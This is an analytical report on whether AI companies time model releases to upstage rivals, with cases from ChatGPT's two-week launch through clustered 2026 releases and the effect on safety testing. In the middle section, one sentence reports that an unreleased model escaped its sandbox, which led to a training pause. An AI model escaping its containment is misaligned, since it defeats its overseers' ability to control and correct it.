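# Rival Launch Timing Among AI Companies and What It Shows About Release Racing

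## What counter-programming is and how a model's launch date is chosen

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI showed GPT-4o, a new AI model that takes in and produces text, sound and images (OpenAI, *Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024). The next day, Google opened I/O, its yearly conference for software developers, and more or less promised to put AI into all of its products (Nover, *Google and OpenAI's competition heats up*, 2024). OpenAI timed its event deliberately, according to Android Central's *Google showcases a potential answer to GPT-4o ahead of I/O* (2024).

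Launch dates are public, but they may not show how much a rival's plans affect when a company releases a model. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI's launch came the day before Google's conference, but the timing alone doesn't establish that OpenAI chose the day because of Google. Choosing a Monday over a Thursday to annoy a competitor doesn't affect safety in any important way, but releasing a model a month before the company would otherwise have finished testing it could. From outside the company, the two decisions can look the same.

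### A word from television

Merriam-Webster defines *counterprogramming* as television networks' scheduling of programmes to draw audiences away from what competitors are showing at the same time, and dates the word to about 1966. Dictionary.com dates the verb *counterprogram* slightly earlier, to 1960–65, and includes radio in its definition. In a famous case in January 1992, Fox ran a live episode of the comedy show *In Living Color* against the Super Bowl halftime show. The episode drew 22 million viewers and included an on-screen clock counting down to the second half so that they would not miss the football.

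Aycock (1989), in *A comparision of blunting, hybrid, and counterprogramming television strategies*, a doctoral dissertation on the three big American networks, uses "counterprogramming" for scheduling a different genre against a rival's show and "blunting" for scheduling the same genre. Launching an AI model against a conference full of AI models looks much more like blunting. In ten years of prime-time ratings, Aycock found that the total audience was largest when the networks showed different genres. Two AI launches in one week presumably compete for the same journalists and customers, so a company that gains attention takes much of it from its rival.

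Among AI companies, counter-programming means timing an announcement or release to draw attention away from a rival's event or launch. Two launches a day apart are counter-programming only if at least one of the companies chose its date for that purpose.

The television comparison also fails in one respect. A scheduler moves shows that are finished or certain to be finished by the time they air, but the main question about an AI model is whether it is finished.

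### From training run to public use

A language model starts with a training run, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that training times grew about 40% a year among 38 of the largest language models released after 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile.

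In a simple model, a developer wants to finish training on a fixed date and can choose only when to start. Starting earlier allows more days of training but locks in older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* yields useful training in proportion to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which peaks at *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's median figures are threefold improvement a year for methods and 1.35-fold for chips. So *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, and 1/*g* is 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median for the longest sensible run. Actual runs have mostly been shorter. Around the time of Meta's Llama 3, in 2024, large runs often took up to 90 days. But even a 90-day run is too long for a company to start one in response to a rival's launch next month.

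Training runs also fall behind schedule. The leading companies keep their training logs private, so the best detail comes from a smaller developer. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives the full history of six models built at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. While the largest was training, its error rate kept jumping. Forty times, the team had to go back past the latest saved copy of the model to an older one, losing up to 4,217 of the run's 450,000 steps. At one point they restarted from the same saved copy more than forty times before going back further solved the problem. Each rewind lost only a small share of the run, but the interruptions would have made it hard to keep to an exact launch date.

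The end of a training run is easier to move than its start. Developers commonly shrink the size of each adjustment to the model on a schedule set to finish at a planned last step, and stopping early disrupts that schedule. But for five of its six models, the K2 Team kept the adjustments at full size until the end of this first stage and tapered them afterwards. A run like that could stop a week early and lose roughly a week's training.

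The next step is further training for behaviour, which developers call post-training. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model by trial and error in five areas, including search and tool use. It merged them in a few minutes, tested the result, and then trained it on worked examples to patch the gaps the tests found. The computing took 13.3 days, but pauses to prepare data and wait for machines made the calendar time longer. A leading company's post-training may look quite different, but this step can move a launch date by days or a few weeks because a team can stop after one round of patching or do another.

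Safety testing, the evaluations a developer runs before release to find dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour, overlaps with both kinds of training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation timetables among the elements of companies' published policies, with tests during training, before deployment (putting the model to use) and after it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also allows for risk assessment at any point in a model's life. The gap between the end of training and the launch therefore doesn't measure the time spent on testing.

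How far testing can move a launch date depends on the results. Rerunning a planned set of evaluations on a slightly changed model probably takes days. But after a bad result, somebody has to build a safeguard, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this. The first signs had appeared in the several weeks before the August post, so OpenAI probably needed more than two weeks just to settle which rules applied, not counting any time spent on the safeguards.

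A problem at an early step can delay every later step. Also on 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Such a pause delays the models in training by about as long as it lasts, unless the company makes up the time later.

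Before a general release, a developer may try the model on a small group, such as its own staff or selected customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release. For health products, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes clinical pilots, staged rollouts and "silent shadow trials", in which a system runs alongside ordinary work without affecting it. A hospital pilot is hard to rush, but a preview for a few software firms can end a few days early, and an event the size of Google I/O is a plausible reason for doing so.

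Then the company needs chips to run the model. The largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes, and the chips the K2 Team used hold 141 gigabytes each, so running one copy takes at least six of them. Storing each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the space, and *K2-Horizon* also describes an add-on that makes models produce text up to 2.2 times faster. This kind of engineering takes weeks. A company can move chips from other work within days if it is willing to disrupt that work, but a new data centre takes many months at least.

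The announcement is the easiest step to reschedule. A company can publish a blog post an hour earlier than planned. A conference is an exception because the organiser has to book a hall and invite people months ahead. Rivals can easily time a launch against it, since everyone knows the date and the host can't move it.

A company may announce a model weeks before people can use it. It can open the model to paying customers first, then to developers, then to everyone, or it can show a feature and promise it for later. "Launch date" can therefore mean either the day a company announces a model or the day people can use it. Staging a release lets a company claim a date even if it is short of chips or still finishing part of the product.

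A launch date shifts by months early in this sequence and by hours at the end. In an analysis of how long AI chips stay in use, Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. During that time, a company could move its launch date in response to a rival's schedule without changing the training run.

### The day, the interval and the state of the model

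"Release timing" can mean the day a company chose for a launch, the interval between its releases (its release cadence), or the model's state when it shipped. People who argue about racing often draw conclusions about the interval or the model's state from evidence about the day.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A company, Alder, launched its last model on 20 September. Its next model passes every internal test by 1 March, and Alder plans to launch it on 20 March and another on 20 September. Then a competitor, Birch, announces an event for 12 March, and Alder moves its launch up to 11 March.

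Birch has moved Alder's launch nine days earlier but has changed nothing else that matters. The model is the same file it would have been on the 20th, with the same tests behind it. The gap before this launch shrinks from 181 days to 172 and the gap after it grows from 184 to 193, so Alder's average gap is still 182.5 days.

Alder still engaged in release racing in the literal sense, which means releasing earlier than a company would if no rival were about to release, because it moved a planned launch forward in response to Birch. But it matters where the nine days came from, and here they came from idle time. If Alder's safety tests had been due to run until 15 March, launching on the 11th would have meant cutting the last four days of testing or doing them after the launch, and the public record would show the same launch date.

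Counter-programming can also delay a release. Suppose Alder had meant to launch on 4 March but held the model back a week to launch the day before Birch's event. A launch next to a rival's event is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anybody hurried.

### Three kinds of readiness

A model is ready when it meets its developer's own standards for capability, safety testing and serving capacity, and these three standards work differently.

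Capability readiness means that a model works well enough to be worth releasing, which depends partly on what other models are available. The K2 Team, for example, compared its largest model with four open models released at around the same time. A competitor's launch can make a model that seemed ready look unimpressive within days, which gives a company a reason besides publicity to launch first.

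Safety readiness means that the developer has finished the tests it requires and judges the remaining risk acceptable. The developer sets this standard itself, and people decide whether a model meets it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Deciding whether safeguards are sufficient requires judgement, and at least some of the people involved probably know what a competitor has planned for the following week.

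The third requirement is serving capacity, which means having enough chips and efficient enough software to handle the expected users. A company that falls short can still launch to some of its customers, such as a tenth of them if it has a tenth of the chips it wants.

A model is ready to launch only once it has met all three bars. If Alder's model was good enough on 10 February, had its chips by 24 February and passed its safety tests on 1 March, the earliest launch date is 1 March. Rushing the tests could have brought that date forward by up to five days, while getting the chips sooner would not have changed it. When the chips come last, a company under pressure gains nothing by cutting its tests short. Outsiders rarely know which of the three came last.

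The readiness window runs from the earliest date a model meets the developer's requirements for release to the latest launch date the developer would accept. A wide window lets a company respond to a rival's launch without compromising the model. If the window is narrow or hasn't opened yet, launching earlier means lowering one of the requirements.

This suggests three explanations for why rival launches fall so close together. The first is that, because of rivalry, companies build, test and release models sooner than they would if no competitor were about to do the same. The second is that a model's readiness determines a window of days or weeks, and rivalry affects only which day the company picks within it. The third is that shared calendars and chance explain most of the clustering, because companies that release often and favour the same weeks of the year will repeatedly launch close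 together without intending to.

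## The documented cases, 2023 to 2026

Choosing between these explanations requires cases, and the public evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Often the only public information is the two launch dates. Sometimes a company clearly knew its rival's date well in advance, and sometimes a reporter writes that it timed its launch to match. The cases therefore need to be sorted by strength of evidence before anyone draws conclusions from them.

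### A ladder of evidence

Evidence that a rival's plans affected a launch date can sit on one of four rungs, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Coincidence.** The dates fall close together, and nothing else connects them.
2. **Known date.** The rival's date was public when the company set its own.
3. **Reported motive.** Reporters say the company chose or moved its date because of the rival.
4. **Admitted motive.** The company says so itself, or its documents do.

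All three explanations predict some coincidences, so a case on the bottom rung does little to separate them.

A company that knows a rival's launch date can schedule its own launch to compete with it or to avoid it. This rung is useful mainly because the company could have stayed away. If a developer wants attention for its own model and knows that a competitor will fill the news on Tuesday, it has a fairly good reason to avoid Monday. If it picks Monday anyway, it either wanted the clash or didn't mind it.

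Outsiders usually can't see when a company chose its launch date. A company that launches a week after its rival may have set its date a month earlier. A case therefore belongs on the known-date rung only if the rival's date was public early enough that the company must have known it when choosing its own.

A journalist's account of a company's motive adds information when the journalist has talked to someone involved in the decision. Much of the coverage, though, seems to call launches "preemptive", an "answer" or "dueling" only because of their timing, which tells readers nothing they can't see from the dates themselves.

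The best evidence that a company timed a launch to upstage a competitor is an admission, though an executive may enjoy taking credit for the timing when the product was simply ready that day. An internal email from before the launch would be stronger evidence than a claim made afterward.

The ladder ranks the strength of the evidence that a rival's plans affected a launch date, regardless of how far the launch moved. A shift of an hour might be on the top rung and a shift of a month on the bottom. Evidence about the day of a launch can also be on a different rung from evidence about the hour.

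### GPT-4o and Google I/O

Google already seemed to be reacting to rivals at its 2023 I/O conference, a year before GPT-4o. Looking back in May 2024, Sharon Goldman of Fortune remembered the event as defensive and full of half-considered products and demonstrations. She wrote that it "seemed rushed and designed to simply match Microsoft and OpenAI". If her impression is right, the rivalry changed what Google presented but not the date. A list of launch dates would miss this, even though showing products too early is closer to what people fear from racing than moving a launch to a different day is.

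In 2024 the conference opened on Tuesday 14 May, a date that had long been public. OpenAI gave much less notice of its own event. By Friday 10 May it was saying that it would neither launch GPT-5 imminently nor unveil a search product to compete with Google's. Google's share price rose a little on the news, according to *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024).

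OpenAI then held its livestream on Monday 13 May. Different parts of GPT-4o reached the public at different times:

- Some paying ChatGPT customers began to get the text and image features that day.
- Business customers were to get them "soon".
- The new voice mode was to reach ChatGPT Plus subscribers "in the coming weeks".

OpenAI's own announcement allowed "weeks and months" for the remaining sound and video features, and listed infrastructure, usability and safety as work still to do. (Whether the date cut into GPT-4o's safety testing is a separate matter, for a later section.)

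During the live demonstration, the sound cut out often while the researchers were talking, Metz and Ghaffary reported, and after helping one of them with an algebra problem, the model made a flirtatious remark about the researcher's outfit. Finished products can also fail in demonstrations, so these faults don't prove that anybody hurried. But the voice mode clearly wasn't ready for customers. By announcing it before releasing it, OpenAI could present it on the Monday before I/O instead of some weeks after the event.

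The text model may have been ready well before the launch on 13 May. In the preceding weeks, an unidentified chatbot that seemed to match GPT-4 appeared on a site where people compare models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at it. If this was an early GPT-4o, as rumoured, OpenAI already had a working model in public use and could have chosen from a range of launch dates.

Business Insider's *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI* (2024) reported that "some people" thought OpenAI chose the Monday because of Google, and quoted an X user who called the timing "vicious". Fortune called the launch "preemptive", and Android Central had called the timing deliberate. The case would count as a reported motive if any of these outlets had learned this from someone at OpenAI, but Business Insider gives only onlookers' opinions, and Fortune names no source for its description. It is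 therefore safest to place GPT-4o on the known-date rung. It is a strong case for that rung because OpenAI knew Google's date, had nearly every other weekday of the spring available, and chose the weekday immediately before Google's.

About 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream, Google posted a video on X of its voice assistant, Gemini, answering questions about what a phone camera could see. In the clip, someone points the camera at a stage and asks what is going on, and Gemini replies that people seem to be preparing for a large event. The feature closely resembled what OpenAI was about to show. Business Insider wrote that Google "appeared to try to outplay" OpenAI. Google didn't immediately respond to its request for comment, which came outside working hours.

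The time of the livestream was public, so this is also a known-date case, with Google as the company doing the timing. Google's teaser showed the same kind of feature half an hour before the rival's show, which probably needs a special explanation. A teaser that Monday would otherwise be ordinary, since companies post them the day before their own conferences, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also posted on X about looking forward to I/O "tomorrow".

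Google released no model on the Monday, however. At most, it made part of an announcement a day early, which is about the easiest way to bring a schedule forward.

It isn't obvious that OpenAI gained much either. By the Wednesday, Fortune had concluded that Google was "sitting pretty", because it could put its models into search, email, maps and phones that billions of people already used. That is one journalist's judgment after two days, but it suggests that launching a day earlier had not decided which company came out ahead that week.

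### Two launches within minutes: 5 February 2026

On Thursday 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) wrote that the two came out "within minutes of each other" and that both companies presented their models as useful for more than code.

Both releases were substantial. Opus 4.6 could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once and run teams of AI agents that divide a project among themselves. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* that Anthropic offered the teams only as a research preview. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its top-performing coding model and emphasised that it could also write documentation and presentations.

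OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, carried an article describing OpenAI's announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* opens with the same sentences, so the two pages count as one source. The second article reportedly said that both companies had scheduled their launches for 10 a.m. Pacific time. It also puts the launches on a Wednesday, which is wrong, so the word "timed" may not have been chosen carefully either.

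Even if we accept the article, it is only about the hour. Two San Francisco companies that both like to publish in the middle of the morning will publish at about the same minute whenever they pick the same day, so the shared hour is no more surprising than the shared day. None of these accounts explains why the companies picked the same day. We therefore place the hour on the reported-motive rung, with weak support, and continue to class the day as a coincidence.

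The companies had at least one good reason to choose that week independently of each other's plans. Both had bought advertisements for the Super Bowl on Sunday 8 February. OpenAI used its slot to promote Codex, its coding app, and probably wanted its best coding model out by then. Anthropic's advertisements had also started a public quarrel. Altman called them "funny" but "clearly dishonest", and Fortune (2026) treated the "dueling releases" as part of a rivalry that had spread from models to brands. That rivalry gave each company a motive to disrupt the other's launch, but they had much the same motive in January and March, so it can't explain why both launched on 5 February.

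Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 beat competing models including OpenAI's older GPT-5.2, so it had apparently prepared its announcement without scores for GPT-5.3-Codex. This is a small clue about what Anthropic knew, but it could have heard a rumour of the launch date without seeing any test results.

The two companies launched minutes apart that morning, so neither can have changed its training or testing in response to the other's launch. A gap of a week is less dramatic, but it gives a company more time to change something besides when it publishes.

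### Four companies in three days: September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models in the first days of September 2026. One of them had already explained publicly why its model was late.

The late model was OpenAI's Astra, the subject of its August warning about cybersecurity. Rumours had put the release earlier in the summer. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing. By the end of August, the industry knew Astra was coming, but OpenAI had not given a release date.

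On Tuesday 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). OpenAI published *Path to Astra* the same day and said that week that its own release would come soon.

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday 2 September, according to *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim*, from the newsletter Learn Prompting. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in its coding tool and developer service the same day, but held back the model's most thorough reasoning setting until it could "finish additional safety testing" (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, Meta, 2026).

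On Thursday 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it "in the coming days".

Some observers saw strategy in the order of the launches. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who wrote, "Releasing Fable 5.1 before Astra is quite a flex." Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* (2026), an issue of a newsletter for AI engineers, described the run-up to Astra as a "familiar window to take the narrative" and expected Gemini Flash 3.8 and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, to launch in it too. But it added that this was perhaps not the best way to look at Anthropic's launch, which had drawn plenty of attention on its merits.

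The idea of a window is plausible. If a big launch is coming soon on an unknown day, companies with smaller or equal launches do better to release first, and several companies reasoning this way would launch close together just before it. But neither Baker nor the newsletter reported anything from inside Anthropic, so this is an inference from the dates.

Anthropic also had other reasons to release that week. It was widely expected to file for a stock market listing in September, and investors like to see a current product. The release combined a new model with a 75% cut in the price of text the model has already processed, new privacy protections for businesses, and safeguards that interrupted users less often. Several teams had to finish their work for these to appear together. Anthropic could have moved the release forward by a few days after seeing OpenAI's August posts, but it probably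 did not assemble the whole package in two weeks because of them.

The public evidence suggests that OpenAI delayed Astra. The only reason it gave for the timing was extra safety work, which pushed the launch into the same week as the other three. The cluster would have been smaller if OpenAI had kept to the rumoured summer date. OpenAI might still have rushed the last step to follow Anthropic quickly. But the launch page quotes the maker of Devin, a coding agent, on adding Astra to its product "on launch day", so OpenAI had arranged at least part of the launch with an outside company beforehand.

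Meta's comparison chart set Muse Spark 1.3 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but left out Fable 5.1, which had come out the day before. This suggests that Meta had already finished the chart and kept to its plan, though it may simply have seen Opus 5 as the closer competitor. OpenAI claimed wins over Fable 5.1 on several tests, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* (Kanchwala, 2026), so it must have added those figures within two days. A company can copy a rival's published scores into a chart in an afternoon, so this is evidence of when OpenAI finished its announcement, not its model.

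None of the September launches ranks above the coincidence rung. OpenAI's intentions were public, but Astra had no launch date until launch week, so the launches don't qualify as responses to a known date.

The cluster's apparent size depends on who is counting. Learn Prompting counted three companies in three days, without Meta. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) counted four "frontier labs" in 72 hours. Neither count included World Labs, which released a model of three-dimensional scenes, also called Astra, on 1 September. Latent Space thought that release would have led the news on a normal day. If observers can add or drop companies after seeing the dates, they can find a busy week more easily than they should.

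The gap between launches also depends on what counts as a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both made news about their models on 1 September, two days before any customer had access to Astra. The gap was longer than two days when measured by general availability, because most of OpenAI's customers had to wait.

### Gaps of about a week: April and November 2026

Reporters also link launches that are further apart. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* described OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on Thursday 23 April 2026 as coming "just one week after" Anthropic's latest model, which was Claude Opus 4.7.

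A company can move a launch within a week, but it can't produce a model that quickly. Some employees of the chipmaker Nvidia had been testing GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release, so the model existed before Anthropic launched Opus 4.7. Paying subscribers got GPT-5.5 on launch day, but developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait for OpenAI to finish extra protections against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI may have gone ahead with a partial release because Anthropic had just launched, or because OpenAI often releases products in stages, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

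OpenAI's executives had spoken of Anthropic's rise as a "code red" and a "wake-up call", and the company had turned its attention to business customers as a result. This is good evidence that Anthropic affected what OpenAI wanted to build. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 came out on the 23rd. (The phrase "code red" also attaches to GPT-5.2, the December 2025 model that 9to5Mac describes as a response to Gemini and that a later section takes up.)

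The November pair had a similar gap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on Monday 9 November, 67 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) called them "the company's answer to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra". An answer that takes 67 days is ordinary competition. Companies in any industry improve their products when a competitor does, and they don't need to move a launch date to do it.

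Anthropic again had its own reasons to want a release. An updated filing had just shown that its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, and Forlini thought these might be its last big models before the stock market listing.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on Tuesday 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as a model for the hardest projects and Sol, its cheaper companion, as the one for everyday work. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional tasks at 5% of the cost. It also noted that Fable 5.2's published results left out nine tasks on which a substitute model had stepped in, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI had evidently read Fable 5.2's results closely during those eight days.

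GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. OpenAI also cut its price for input that the model has already processed from $1 to 40 cents, still double Anthropic's 20 cents.

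OpenAI could have changed its price as late as the evening before the launch. If it reacted to Fable 5.2 at all, it most likely changed the price, followed by the comparison charts and then the launch date. The matching prices suggest a reaction at least as strongly as the eight-day gap does, but they don't prove copying, since both companies started from the same price and 20% is a natural size for a cut.

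Anthropic waited 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI waited 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The first pair of launches was two days apart, so the six-day difference in intervals put the second pair eight days apart. Two companies that release at similar intervals and happen to launch in the same week will keep launching near each other for some time, even if neither considers the other's plans. However, the similar intervals might themselves be a result of rivalry.

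### The cases side by side

The table gives each case the highest rung that its evidence supports. "Gap" means the time between announcements.

| Date | Companies | Gap | What shipped | What each company said | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 May 2024 | OpenAI, then Google | One day | GPT-4o's text and image features to some paying users; voice mode later. Google opened I/O | OpenAI: no GPT-5 and no search product that Monday. Google: Hassabis was excited for I/O | Known date |
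| 13 May 2024 | Google, then OpenAI | About 30 minutes | Google posted a video and released no model | Google gave no immediate comment on the timing | Known date |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6, with agent teams as a preview; GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic: better than GPT-5.2 on selected tests. OpenAI: its top coding model | Coincidence for the day; reported motive, weakly, for the hour |
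| 16 and 23 April 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | One week | Claude Opus 4.7; GPT-5.5 to subscribers, with developers to follow | OpenAI: "a new class of intelligence", with more cyber protections to finish | Coincidence |
| 1–3 September 2026 | Anthropic, then Google and Meta, then OpenAI | One day between each | Claude Fable 5.1; Gemini 3.8 Flash; Muse Spark 1.3 without its top setting; GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations | Anthropic: the most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. Meta: top setting to follow safety testing. OpenAI: slowed Astra for safety testing | Coincidence |
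| 9 and 17 November 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Eight days | Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic: better than competitors at coding. OpenAI: ahead of Fable 5.2 at a fraction of the cost | Coincidence |

No company in these cases said it had chosen a release date because of a rival. The companies talked freely about each other's test scores and prices, but when they gave a reason for timing, as OpenAI did for Astra and Meta did for its top reasoning setting, they cited safety testing. The lack of such statements is weak evidence either way. It is what one would expect if rivalry had little effect on the dates, but few companies would want to tell customers or regulators about that effect even if it were large.

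The known-date rung contains only the two cases from May 2024, and both involve a scheduled event. Companies mostly keep the dates of ordinary model releases secret until the day. A rival that wanted to time a launch against one would need a leak or a good guess, and outsiders would have trouble telling that it had known the date. Some of the coincidences in the table could therefore belong on a higher rung.

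### Who moves and who gets targeted

In this section, the mover is the company that may have timed its launch around another company's, and the target is that other company.

OpenAI moved its launch in the best-supported case, GPT-4o, and also in February 2026 if OODA Loop's account is correct. It also launched seven days after Anthropic in April 2026, two days after in September and eight days after in November. Judging by the dates alone, OpenAI could appear to habitually respond to its rivals within days.

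The same three pairs also fit the opposite explanation. Anthropic may have known each time that an OpenAI model was coming and launched first. For September, this is the "window" that Latent Space described, with Anthropic as the mover and OpenAI as the target. The order of two launches doesn't show which company adjusted to the other, because a company can react to an expected launch as well as to a past one.

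Launching first let Anthropic call Fable 5.1 the most advanced model for coding, two days before OpenAI claimed to have beaten it. OpenAI gave up the first headlines but could choose which of Anthropic's scores to compare itself with. Pre-emption, which means acting early because going second is worse, explains only the decision to launch first. The clearest example of it is still OpenAI's Monday launch in May 2024.

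Google was both the target of the GPT-4o launch and, with its own teaser the same day, the mover. It was a target partly because it holds I/O every year on a publicly known date. Anthropic appears in every 2026 case, but this list includes no comparable event for it, so a rival would have had to learn its launch dates some other way.

Meta appears once, with the release of Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, and nothing indicates that it timed the launch to a rival's or that a rival timed one to Meta's. The press included the model in the rush because of its release date, but Meta's own chart left out the model that had come out the day before.

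## The view that rivalry sets the schedule

People who hold this view think rivalry shortens the work itself, so models and products come out weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of Arena, which tests and ranks AI models, told Reuters for a June 2026 story that OpenAI and Anthropic were in "all-out war". The story ran as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). He said that whenever Anthropic releases something, the bet will be that OpenAI follows soon, "and vice versa". He could already point to the launches of February and April, and OpenAI soon followed Anthropic again in September and November, so his prediction has held so far. But he didn't define "soon", and both companies release so often that one of them usually has something coming.

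Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has made a more worrying version of the argument. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that cast Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's, as Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. Toner and her co-authors thought that this avoided the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. In their version, one company's launch makes the others hurry, and the others hurry by doing less careful work. (Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over GPT-4o make a related charge, which a later section examines.)

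### ChatGPT's two weeks

The best evidence for this view comes from the launch of ChatGPT, which started the current boom. Anthropic later said that it trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and kept it from the public to do safety research. At OpenAI, some employees were building a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. According to Daily Sabah, four people told Reuters that OpenAI at one point considered launching the chat assistant in March 2023, alongside its next big model, GPT-4.

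In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the instruction as "We got to ship this in two weeks." OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, at least three months before the date it had considered.

The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. According to Techyes (2024), which carries an article from The Verge, much of the system already existed, but nobody had tested it for security weaknesses. The team spent much of the two weeks on red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said he would not have wanted to release it just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be.

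Few people outside the team had a chance to object to ChatGPT's launch. According to the South China Morning Post, Toner said the board wasn't told in advance and learned of it on Twitter. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023). Some who did know were nervous that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that Altman went ahead anyway, hoping to beat a competitor to market and see how ordinary people would use it.

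This secrecy also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", and companies don't usually hold board meetings about previews. The highest guess in an office betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

Schulman, who made the final decision on the date according to Techyes, left for Anthropic in 2024. He joined Jan Leike, another senior OpenAI figure, who had left over concern that OpenAI was putting business priorities ahead of safety, as Techyes also reported. People often cite Leike's departure as evidence of racing, but it's weaker evidence than the ChatGPT story. A company can put business ahead of safety without facing a rival, and Techyes's account of his complaint doesn't include a launch date.

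### What the earlier accounts add

Reuters published its account three and a half years after the launch, when the feud between the two companies was big news. People tend to remember old decisions in light of later quarrels, so it's worth checking what the people involved said at the time.

Within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, a New York Times column came close to this view. In the column, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, people with knowledge of OpenAI said that some executives feared rivals might upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. The executives also hoped that releasing an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. So they updated a chatbot they had never released and launched it 13 days after telling staff. The column doesn't name the rivals.

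Other early accounts put more weight on trouble inside the company. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, traced the chatbot to early 2022, when a team began building it to improve OpenAI's language models. The first outside testers were lukewarm because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company released ChatGPT almost as a "Hail Mary". Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), also reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn but changed course in November, after the specialised versions failed to catch on internally and while tools like the image generator Stable Diffusion were attracting many people to AI. Kahn also raised the possibility that the launch was tied to OpenAI's fundraising, which was under way at the time, but OpenAI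 said the timing was a coincidence.

These accounts can all be true. The failed expert chatbots explain why OpenAI had a nearly finished product, and the hope for feedback explains why releasing an old model seemed worthwhile. But a rumour that a competitor was about to launch explains the two-week deadline better than either, since OpenAI could have collected feedback in January.

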